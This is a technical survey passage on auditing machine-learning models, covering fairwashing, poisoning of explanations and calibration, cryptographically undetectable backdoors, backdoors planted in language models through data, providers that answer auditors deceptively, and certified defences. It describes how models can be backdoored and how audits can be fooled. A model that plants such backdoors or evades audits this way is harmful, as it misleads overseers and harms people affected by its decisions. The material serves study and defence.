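Using a misleading explanation to hide the influence of race or gender in this way is a form of fairwashing. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) quotes the 2019 paper that introduced the term, which defines it as promoting the false perception that a company's model is fair when it might not be. The definition doesn't specify a method, so it covers both changing the model, as Anders and colleagues did, and biasing the background data.

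A company can also fairwash without changing either. Many explanations are simpler models, such as a short list of rules, that imitate the real one. The company can look for one that makes nearly the same decisions but treats the groups more equally, then present it as the explanation. This involves no poisoning, because all the data is genuine and the deception lies in the choice of the simpler model.

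Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, ask how closely such a substitute can match the real model. Let $b$ be the real model, $e$ the substitute and $X$ the group of people who might challenge its decisions. The fidelity of the substitute is the share of people for whom the two models agree:

$$\mathrm{fidelity}(e) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\{e(x) = b(x)\}$$

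They define a fairwashing attack as finding an interpretable model $e$, derived from $b$ and $X$, that is fairer than $b$ by a given measure. The simplest of their four measures, statistical parity, is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. The others compare those rates only among people with the same true outcome. The attacker maximises fidelity while keeping unfairness below a chosen limit. The formal definition doesn't include intent, so an honest developer who simplifies a model could meet it by accidentally producing a fairer substitute.

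Fidelity can stay high because changing a modest number of decisions has a large effect on the gap. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A substitute that differs only in rejecting 25 of the approved men and approving 25 of the rejected women has a gap of 10 points. It disagrees with the real model on 50 of the 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 95%.

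In the experiments, the substitutes were logistic regressions, rule lists or decision trees. The table shows the results for logistic regressions that were at least 50% less unfair than the real model. The fidelity figures hold for all four measures of unfairness. The gaps are the real models' differences in positive decisions.

| Dataset | Groups compared by | Gap in the real models | Fidelity of the substitute |
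|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Gender | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Marketing | Age | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit (missed payments) | Sex | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

The COMPAS result is the most serious because the substitute hides a gap of at least 12 points, although its predictions may differ from the real model's for almost one person in five. On the credit data the gap was only 2 or 3 points, so halving it removes just 1 or 1.5 points.

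Testing a substitute on new people may not expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity and unfairness were usually similar for people whom the attacker hadn't used to build the substitute. They also tested whether a substitute built for one model could explain another, as might happen when a company updates its system. On the income data, one substitute had a fidelity of 95% to the neural network it was built for and 93% to 95% to three other models. This shows that a substitute can match several models trained for the same task. It doesn't show that a substitute can hide a large bias in all of them, because this one's gap in false positive rates was limited to 5 points and the neural network's own gap was only about 6.

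Fidelity alone isn't enough to detect the deception, so the researchers propose calculating how much unfairness varies among all simple models with high fidelity. If some are much fairer than the real model, a fair-looking substitute is weak evidence that the real model is fair. This range was wider on the income data than on COMPAS, and fairwashing was also easier on the income data. An auditor who can obtain the real model's decisions can more simply measure the gap in those decisions directly.

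### Whether to call it poisoning

Researchers disagree about whether altering background data counts as data poisoning. An explanation can depend on both the data used to train the model and the background data used to explain it, which may be the same dataset. If $D$ is the training data and $B$ the background data, the explanation is $g(\theta(D), B)$, where $\theta(D)$ is the trained model. The attacks on partial dependence and SHAP change only $B$.

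The argument for calling this data poisoning is that the attacker, like other poisoners, alters trusted data to change a result. The 2021 paper on partial dependence has "data poisoning" in its title, and Baniecki and colleagues list "data poisoning" and "biased sampling" as names for changing the data behind an explanation while keeping the model fixed. A biased sample also counts, even though it contains only genuine records, because removing examples from a training set is a recognised form of poisoning, and attacks on Bayesian analyses work by deleting or repeating real observations.

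The case against is that poisoning usually means corrupting what a model learns, and here the model learns nothing. In the attacker's problem, $\theta$ is fixed, so the inner optimization disappears:

$$\max_{\tilde{B}} J(\theta, \tilde{B})$$

The attacker no longer has to predict how the victim will train the model, and retraining it or cleaning its training set would leave the false explanation in place.

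The wider use of "poisoning" has already caused confusion. Goethals and colleagues describe the attack on partial dependence as poisoning the training data, although the model in those experiments never changed. "Poisoning of background data" is accurate if the writer makes clear that the model stays the same. Otherwise, readers may take these results as evidence that altered training data can produce a chosen explanation, which is much harder to show.

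### How an auditor can respond

The most direct response to biased selection is for the auditor to draw the background data. A random sample will still differ from the full dataset, but the company can't choose the direction of the error. The auditor needs access to the full dataset, or at least a way to pick records from it at random after the company has committed to its contents. Using every record would remove the selection step, but it would take more computation and expose more personal information. The SHAP software often uses only 100 background rows, chosen at random from a larger dataset.

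If the company has already chosen the sample, someone with the full dataset can test whether it is representative. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, propose giving this role to a supervisory authority above the auditor. In one type of test, the authority draws many random samples, measures how far each is from the full data, and flags the company's sample if it is further away than 95% of them. The paper uses several measures of distance because an attacker may keep one small while another grows. Some manipulated samples still pass. The paper studies samples that make a model's decisions look fair, and does not test manipulation of SHAP explanations.

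The auditor can also fix the background in advance, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the resulting explanation. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for models that detect attacks on computer networks. It uses training records of harmless traffic as the background, so the explanation always compares a suspicious connection with normal ones.

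Fixing the background requires deciding what to compare against. An applicant's SHAP scores can differ depending on whether the background contains all applicants or only successful ones, and either background can be chosen honestly. However, *RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions, though it warns about backgrounds that differ substantially from the training data.

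A third response is to check that the method queries the model at realistic points. Both partial dependence and common versions of SHAP combine values from different people. Setting everyone's age to 18, for example, may create 18-year-olds with 30 years of driving experience. The model's outputs for such people affect the explanation but no real decision. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, exploit this by changing a model's outputs mainly at unrealistic points. On car insurance and COMPAS data, the resulting partial dependence curves hid discrimination while almost all the original predictions stayed the same. This attack changes the model, not the data, but checking for realistic points would help against it.

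The intrusion-detection method includes a check of this kind. For one version of SHAP, it repairs each artificial record to satisfy a set of validity rules before the model scores it. For two other versions, it controls only the background data. Such checks can also help against altered records, like those the genetic algorithm produced for SHAP, some of which lay far from the real data. They help less against a biased selection of genuine records, since every record is real. Conditional dependence avoids many unrealistic combinations, but it was easier to manipulate through the data, so an auditor who switches to it still needs a trustworthy sample.

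These measures don't stop a company from passing an audit and then deploying a different model. An accurate explanation also doesn't establish whether a model is fair. Laberge and colleagues simulated hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects, where past decisions depended on height and muscle mass but not directly on sex. The employer hired 73% of the men and 11% of the women. A model could reproduce that gap without using sex, and a correct SHAP score for sex would then be zero. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on whether the job requires that height and muscle mass, which the score can't show.

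Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that no explanation added after training can certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because that would require assumptions about cause and effect that the data alone can't confirm. If they are right, a trustworthy background sample makes SHAP and partial dependence more useful for finding discrimination, but neither method can prove that a model doesn't discriminate.

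## Why checks of accuracy alone miss these attacks

An auditor who checks only accuracy can approve a model even though an attacker has damaged its robustness, calibration or explanations. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The auditor compares the model's accuracy on held-out data with a fixed minimum or with a reference model.
2. The attack keeps that accuracy within the auditor's tolerance.
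3. The auditor measures nothing else.
4. The model therefore passes.

An auditor will miss these attacks if they leave accuracy unchanged and the auditor measures only accuracy. These conditions often don't hold, because many of the attacks lowered accuracy and an auditor can measure other things.

### What an accuracy audit can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check accuracy on held-out applications, but this reveals little about inputs that rarely occur. The company could build the model so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It could then sell that change to applicants.

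A fixed minimum is a weak check even of accuracy. If the bank requires 85% and clean data would have produced a 92% accurate model, an attack can lower accuracy by seven points and the model will still pass. Comparing the model with a clean reference model is stricter, but a bank that outsources training probably doesn't have one.

Chance also limits what an audit can detect. To distinguish accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the auditor needs roughly this many test inputs per model:

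$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

At a 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), $z_\beta$ is 0.84. For accuracies of 90% and 88%, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.1956 / 0.0004$, or about 3,800 inputs per model.

| Accuracies to distinguish | Test inputs per model |
|---|---|
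| 90% and 85% | 680 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,700 |

The formula applies when each model labels a separate sample. Testing both models on the same sample takes fewer inputs, because only inputs where exactly one model is correct affect the comparison. If the poisoned model newly fails on 4% of inputs and newly succeeds on 2%, about 1,200 inputs are enough to detect the two-point drop.

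Checking accuracy for each class takes much more data. CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class are enough to reliably detect a fall from 90% to about 86%, but not a fall to 88%. If the auditor tests all ten classes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is also 40%. After correcting for this, detecting a two-point drop takes about 6,500 images per class. These calculations account only for random variation in the choice of test inputs, not for variation between random seeds.

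### What the attacks did to accuracy

The attacks had very different effects on accuracy, and the last column shows what an accuracy audit would have needed to notice each one.

| What happened to accuracy | Example | What the audit would need |
|---|---|---|
| It could not change | Wrong labels in a calibration slice, or biased background data | No accuracy check can work |
| It held | Mirage, which lowers confidence for chosen groups | An impractically large test set |
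| It rose | Tao and colleagues' images under adversarial training | A clean reference and a limit on gains |
| It fell in one class | Mehra and colleagues' attack on the digit 8 | Accuracy for each class |
| It fell only under another training method | Tao and colleagues' images under ordinary training | A second model, trained the ordinary way |
| It fell overall | *Deferred Poisoning* on CIFAR-10 | A clean reference or a high minimum |

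Measuring accuracy for each class would have exposed the attack on certified radius. The auditor could detect the six-point drop on the digit 8 with about 160 test images of that digit per model, and a few dozen images of ships would have been more than enough on CIFAR-10. Detecting the same drop on the digit 8 from overall accuracy would take about 4,700 images per model, if the other digits were unaffected.

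Even separate figures for the targeted group wouldn't reveal Mirage, which barely changed accuracy there.

Backdoors often preserve accuracy too. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested six backdoors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was from 95.3% to 94.7%. If each model were tested on a separate sample, an auditor would need about 20,700 images per model to detect that drop reliably, about twice as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

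### Measuring more than accuracy

A robustness test on trusted images would reveal most attacks on robustness, provided the auditor knows what result to expect. Tao and colleagues' poisoned model scored 35% under AutoAttack, which would be a good result on a harder dataset, so the auditor needs a reference result for the same task, training method and disturbance budget. Published results can provide that reference for a standard dataset, but not for a company's private data.

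The test images must also be clean, and images held out from a poisoned dataset may not be. In Tao and colleagues' Gaussian example, a robustness test on poisoned held-out data would only move the features back to their clean values, where the model is almost always right. Measured robust accuracy would be nearly 100%, when the true figure is about 0.05%.

A reliability diagram needs no clean reference model, because the standard for every task is the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The diagram does require correct labels, enough predictions in each bin, and a sample that includes the people or objects the attacker targeted. In a bin with 100 predictions and 90% accuracy, the measured accuracy has a standard error of three percentage points.

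Poisoned calibration labels can make a miscalibrated model look perfectly calibrated on a reliability diagram. In the earlier example, 20% of the labels were wrong, which led temperature scaling to lower a 90% accurate model's confidence to 72%. If the auditor draws the diagram with equally faulty labels, the model's apparent accuracy is also 72%, so its point lies on the diagonal.

Explanations are harder to check because nobody knows in advance what the right explanation is. A deletion test can expose a false saliency map but not poisoned recourse. The auditor can find poisoned recourse only by comparing the model with one trained on trusted data. This comparison also depends on the data used to compute the explanations. If both models' SHAP scores rely on the same biased background sample, the scores may agree but still be misleading. A deletion test has a similar weakness if the auditor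 fills the deleted parts with average values from a dataset the provider supplied.

### Models that pass every efficient test

Clean data and a good reference aren't enough if the attacker trained the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can produce a model that efficient tests cannot distinguish from a robust one. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change the model's label for any input by altering that input slightly.

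Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ the backdoored one. For every efficient test $T$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{P}(T(h) = \text{pass}) - \mathbb{P}(T(\tilde{h}) = \text{pass})\,\big| \leq \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and the right-hand side becomes negligible as $\lambda$ grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of $\lambda$. An accuracy check is one such test, and so is a search for adversarial examples. If the honest training method produces robust models, $\tilde{h}$ passes the same robustness tests as $h$, even though every input to $\tilde{h}$ has an adversarial example nearby.

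How widely this applies depends on what the auditor can see. It covers every training method if the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The trainer builds a check into the model that treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest and changes the label if the signature is valid. Neither random testing nor a deliberate search is likely to find such an input, because that would require forging a signature.

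If the auditor can also inspect the parameters, the proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer and fixed, random first-layer weights. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution that looks random to any efficient test but contains a secret direction, and moving an input in that direction changes the label the network assigns. The attack works even if the client dictates the data and the training program, because the trainer only has to tamper with the random numbers.

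*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof doesn't apply to pretrained networks, whose weights don't follow a known random distribution. A later extension covers arbitrary networks and language models, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also object that in one of the 2022 constructions, outsiders without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides. By the same indistinguishability argument, the honestly trained network must be about as easy to fool, so that backdoor gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoors in a class of deep networks that are hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. Again, only the random numbers for the first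 layer change. However, their backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, which is a different effect from the loss of robustness discussed here.

Practical versions of the method can fail much simpler tests. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends it to modern image networks. ResNet18 kept its 98% accuracy in one experiment on blood-cell images, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% to 89%. An auditor with a clean reference model could detect that drop with about 480 test images per model.

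A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so repeating the process with new values of $u$ and taking a majority vote makes errors rare.

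The same idea provably removes backdoors from a model if the true labels at least approximately follow certain simple rules, such as a linear or polynomial function. The defender queries the model at random inputs that the attacker could not have singled out. Randomized smoothing offers less protection because it queries only points close to the original input, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's outputs at all of them. The assumption about the true labels is strong, and there is no such proof for tasks as complex as recognising photographs.

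### Attackers who only alter data

These proofs do not apply to an attacker who only poisons data. They assume a trainer who writes a signature check into the network or chooses its random numbers. A data poisoner can do neither, so the network would have to learn the hidden mechanism from examples during the victim's ordinary training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because existing methods can find the unusual patterns such backdoors leave in a network's internal representations.

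*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising trigger inputs if the rule is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. Whenever the attacker succeeds, the defender can run the same training program and obtain a model that recognises the rule about as well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 training triggers, the attacker's and the defender's accuracy on new inputs were:

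| Rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples for the hard rule but did no better than guessing on new ones.

The theorem concerns reconstructing the secret rule, not noticing that one exists, so it doesn't prove that an auditor can detect poisoned data. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which an unsuspecting victim won't have. The theorem excludes attacks that optimise the inputs themselves against the secret rule. It also doesn't cover attacks that work without a trigger, such as those by Tao and colleagues and Mehra and colleagues, which alter the images but not the labels.

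Lukas and Kerschbaum tested a detector that fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small trusted dataset to remove any backdoor, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the repaired copy. They measured detectability by the AUC for telling poisoned models from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked 69% of the time, with a detectability of only 0.56. With 20 images, success rose to 99% and detectability to 0.80. Adding more poisoned images also made the backdoor more likely to survive repair, a property Lukas and Kerschbaum call robustness. An attacker therefore has to choose between a backdoor that is hard to notice and one that is hard to remove. Repair using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set reduced the success rate of all six backdoors on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less and lowered accuracy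 by at most two points.

Attackers who control training face less of a trade-off between surviving repair and avoiding detection. When Lukas and Kerschbaum planted a backdoor by adjusting the model's parameters directly, it still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, with a detectability of at most 0.66. Their best attack that only poisoned data and was designed to survive repair was easy to detect.

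They did not test attacks on calibration, explanations or general robustness. *Deferred Poisoning* suggests a similar trade-off, since altering more of the training set made models more fragile but also less accurate. An attack that damages calibration by mislabeling a few calibration examples might avoid this trade-off, because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

### Providers who manipulate the audit

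A provider can also answer an auditor's queries differently from its users' queries. Research on this problem has focused on fairness, often measured as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

A provider may need very few false answers to hide an excess gap between groups from an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that hiding an excess gap of $g$ takes at least $g \times n_{\min}$ changed answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, the provider can hide one percentage point by changing two answers, which alters measured accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

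An auditor can look for false answers by comparing them with labelled data. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, tested this on employment records and photographs of celebrities. The auditor flagged a provider whose answers disagreed with the labels too often. Providers could still hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 points, and in many cases some unfairness remained hidden even with 5,000 queries. The check worked best for recognising smiles, because honest models are consistently accurate at that task and the auditor could therefore set a strict limit on errors.

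Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the auditor's reference must be secret. If the provider knows which sets of answers the auditor will consider plausible, and at least one of those sets is fair, the provider can give that one. A public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for auditing a dishonest provider.

Godinot and colleagues instead hide the auditor's questions from the provider. The provider first labels a large set of candidate inputs and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers through a cryptographic protocol that doesn't reveal which ones it picked. A dishonest provider has to falsify answers throughout the candidate set, which makes it more likely that one of them conflicts with a correct answer the auditor already has. The table shows the chance of catching a provider that hides half of its gap when the auditor has 50 queries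 whose correct answers it knows.

| Audit | Answers changed | Caught in an ordinary audit | Caught with hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 39 → 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay (hate speech), language | 7 → 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol helps little on HateDay because the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data and the gap is tiny, so the provider needs few false answers. Godinot and colleagues expect the method to work for other measures. Calibration seems to suit it if the provider commits to confidences as well as labels. A search for adversarial examples suits it less well, because each new query depends on earlier answers and the candidate set is fixed in advance.

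These protocols matter when the provider is the attacker, as with Mirage or fairwashing. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data has no reason to falsify answers, so the auditor's main problem in that case is deciding what to measure.

### What official rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to achieve appropriate levels of robustness and cybersecurity as well as accuracy. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, both of which the article names.

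Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limits and doesn't mention calibration. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but doesn't prescribe a test for whether explanations are faithful. Article 15's duty to resist attacks concerns unauthorised third parties, so it applies poorly to a lender that manipulates its own model.

These duties are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The postponement left the duties on risk management and data governance unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mostly bought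 time and did little to fix the Act's underlying problems.

NIST's taxonomy warns that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse on robustness and fairness. It describes attacks and mitigations, but it is voluntary guidance and doesn't set tests that a model must pass.

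## What existing guarantees against poisoning cover

An audit measures one finished model. A certified defence against poisoning instead comes with a proof about every model that an attacker could cause the victim to train. If $M$ is the training procedure and $\mathcal{T}(D)$ again contains all the altered training sets the attacker can produce, the proof establishes that

$$P\big(M(\tilde{D})\big) \text{ holds for every } \tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)$$

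for some property $P$. Usually $P$ is that the label of one particular test input stays the same. Such a proof need not limit changes in confidence, robustness or explanations.

### Certificates for training data and for test inputs

A model can have a certified radius without a poisoning certificate, or the reverse. The radius covers changes to the test input when the model is fixed, while the certificate covers changes to the training data when the test input is fixed.

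An input with a large radius can still change class when an attacker alters one training example. For example, a classifier might put its threshold halfway between two class averages. Trained on ten examples at 0 and ten at 10, it has a threshold of 5, so an input at 1 belongs to the lower class with a radius of 4. If the attacker moves one lower example from 0 to −100, the lower average drops to −10 and the threshold to 0, and the input at 1 changes class.

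Conversely, a label can have a strong poisoning certificate even though a tiny disturbance to the input at test time would change it. Suppose 100 models vote on each photograph, and all 100 label one photograph "ship" and a barely different version of it "truck". An attacker would have to change about half the votes to overturn either label, so both labels can have strong certificates.

### Counting votes

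*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a voting defence that many later ones build on. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. For images, the rule can add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by $k$. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. Each example's assignment depends only on that example, so adding or removing one changes only one part and therefore at most one model.

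The proof assumes the worst about that model, namely that the attacker now controls its vote. Moving one vote from the winning label to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $v_A$ votes and the runner-up $v_B$, the label survives $m$ altered parts whenever

$$v_A - v_B > 2m$$

Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 70 to 30. Nineteen altered examples, each in a different part, leave the winner ahead by at least 51 to 49. Twenty can at most force a tie, which Levine and Feizi award to the lower-numbered class, and twenty-one can make the other class win outright.

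This count assumes that altered examples stay in their parts. Under Levine and Feizi's rule, however, altering an image can move it to a different part, which affects two models. They therefore count each alteration as one removal plus one insertion, so ten altered images could force the tie.

In experiments, the certificates covered at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Most of the robustness attacks described earlier altered thousands of images, far more than the CIFAR-10 certificates cover.

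Splitting the training set into more parts gives more votes but leaves each model with less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to label an input correctly, then with a training set of $N$ examples, any defence can tolerate at most a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit.

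Later work refines the vote among the models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains them on overlapping subsets of the data. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses their logits to hold a second round between the two leading labels. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, unless adding the trigger to a test input is enough for the attack to succeed without any poisoned data.

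Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply voting to text, with each model voting on the next token (a word or part of one). They also certify that the ensemble won't produce a particular harmful token, which can be easier than certifying that nothing changes. For example, if three tokens have 60, 30 and 10 votes, an attacker must change 15 votes for the second token to tie with the first, but 25 for the third to do so. They certified an AI agent's tool calls against an attacker who changes up to 0.5% of the training data. Generation is slow because the whole ensemble must run, and the certificates cover tokens and phrases, not the probabilities behind them.

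### What a certified label leaves open

In the 70 to 30 example, an attacker who alters 19 parts can't change the predicted label but can lower the winning label's share of the vote to 51% or raise it to 89%. The label certificate therefore gives little protection to someone who uses that share as the model's confidence.

The same counting does give a separate limit on the share, because altering $m$ of $k$ parts changes any label's share by at most $m/k$. With three altered parts out of 100, a winner's share of 70% stays between 67% and 73%. This limits how far poisoning can move the confidence, but the confidence may have been badly calibrated before the poisoning.

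Certifying the label at $x$ against poisoning doesn't protect the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label. The vote might be 70 to 30 at $x$ but 51 to 49 at a nearby input, where altering two parts of the training data can overturn it. To guarantee a radius under poisoning, a developer would need a certificate covering every input within that radius of $x$.

Explanations are even harder to guarantee. If a saliency map averages the gradients of all 100 models, one altered model with very large gradients can dominate the map, because the proof doesn't limit what an altered model computes.

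### Bounding every reachable model

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model instead of an ensemble. They keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. At every training step, they calculate how far the attacker's changes could push each parameter and widen the limits accordingly. The result is a box $\Theta$ that contains every set of parameters the attacker could have caused. For any function $J$ of the model,

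$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} J\big(M(\tilde{D})\big) \leq \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta)$$

They use this to certify individual labels, accuracy and, for models that predict numbers, the mean squared error. But $J$ can be any property of the model, so in principle the same box also bounds how much poisoning can damage calibration, robustness and explanations.

Bounds on a model's parameters give bounds on its logits, and therefore on its confidence. In a two-class model, if the logit $z$ must stay between 1 and 3, poisoning can't change the predicted label, but the confidence could be anywhere from 73% to 95%. Averaging such ranges over a trusted test set would bound the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) would be harder to bound tightly, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin.

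The paper already contains the objective needed for robustness, although it presents this as a defence against backdoors. The objective counts a test input as a failure if any allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. An upper bound on these failures over $\Theta$ gives a lower bound on the robust accuracy of every model the attacker could have caused. In an experiment on retinal scans, however, a perturbation of 0.009 brought this certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoning.

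The method also seems able to bound saliency maps, because it already computes ranges for gradients during training, and the gradient of a logit with respect to the input requires the same operations.

These limits may be too loose to be useful, because the box treats every parameter separately. Suppose every reachable model has two weights that add up to 1, each between 0.4 and 0.6. At the input (1, 1) the logit is always 1, but the box also contains the weights (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), which give logits of 0.8 and 1.2. Such errors accumulate during training. In a test with 128 training examples, ten parameters and one flipped label, the parameter ranges had a combined width of 340 with this method and 15 with exact optimization. This method took two seconds, and exact optimization took 54 minutes.

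The larger experiments mostly covered the final layers of pretrained networks. On MNIST, the researchers first reduced each image to 32 features. Voting gave stronger guarantees against flipped labels in every MNIST comparison, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while *Abstract Gradient Training* took a few seconds.

The proof also assumes fixed starting parameters, data order and training settings, so each certificate applies to one random seed. This matters for secondary properties, which can vary widely between seeds even when nobody has altered the data.

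### Exact answers for small models

Sosnin and colleagues' exact method (2026) combines the altered data, every training step and the final test in one mixed-integer optimization problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it gives the strongest allowed attack and guarantees that no other can do more damage. The method certifies the number of test errors or the training loss for a fixed seed.

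The experiments used only linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid limit, but that limit might not be exact.

For models this simple, the attacker's objective could be a property other than accuracy. A linear model's gradient explanation consists of its weights, which are already variables in the problem. If an attacker can disturb each feature by up to $\epsilon$, the worst-case margin is $|z| - \epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, which a mixed-integer program can also express. With two classes, confidence rises with $|z|$, so the exact range of $z$ gives the exact range of confidence. Sosnin and colleagues didn't test these objectives.

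The training loss is a bigger obstacle for calibration. The method can represent squared error and hinge loss exactly, but not cross-entropy, which is used to train most classifiers that output probabilities.

### Random samples and noise

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, from October 2026, trains each model in an ensemble on a random sample of the data. It can also add noise to the training inputs, their labels and the test input. The attacker may alter examples but not add or remove any. Separate budgets limit how many examples the attacker can alter and how much the attacker can change each training input, each label and the test input.

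The framework certifies the ensemble's label using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. If poisoning changes the distribution of the random training samples only slightly, the average vote can't change much either.

Suppose each model trains on 100 random draws and the attacker has altered one example in 1,000. A sample then has a $0.999^{100}$, or about 90.5%, chance of containing no altered example. Poisoning can therefore change any label's expected share of the vote by at most 9.5 percentage points, so it cannot overturn a 70 to 30 result. If the attacker can move each image by at most the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise, the paper's formula lowers the limit to about 3.7 points, because the noise partly hides each alteration.

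If the developer defines confidence as the vote share, this calculation already limits how much it can change. The same theory applies to any bounded quantity averaged over the ensemble. It would cover saliency scores with a fixed maximum, since the cap would stop one altered model from dominating the average.

The framework can also guarantee robustness by letting the attacker alter both the training data and the test input. If the predicted label stays the same under every allowed combination of changes, then no allowed poisoning can make the label change within the test-time budget. On a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, certified accuracy stayed above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images and shift each of them, as well as the test image, by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

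For CIFAR-10 the distance was only 0.5, whereas changing every pixel value by 8/255 can move an image by 1.74. The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, so the method takes a lot of computation even for small images.

These three frameworks consider only bounded changes to the training data and, in some cases, the test input, so they don't cover tampering with calibration or background data. Of the guarantees described earlier, those for conformal prediction sets cover altered calibration data. The larger defence budget in adversarial training only bounds the loss near the original training images.

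### A test that detects effective attacks

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that an attack must be detectable if it works. Their Conformal Separability Test requires a training set known to be clean and another that may be poisoned. For a given input, it computes a conformal prediction set from each training set and raises an alarm if the two prediction sets have no label in common.

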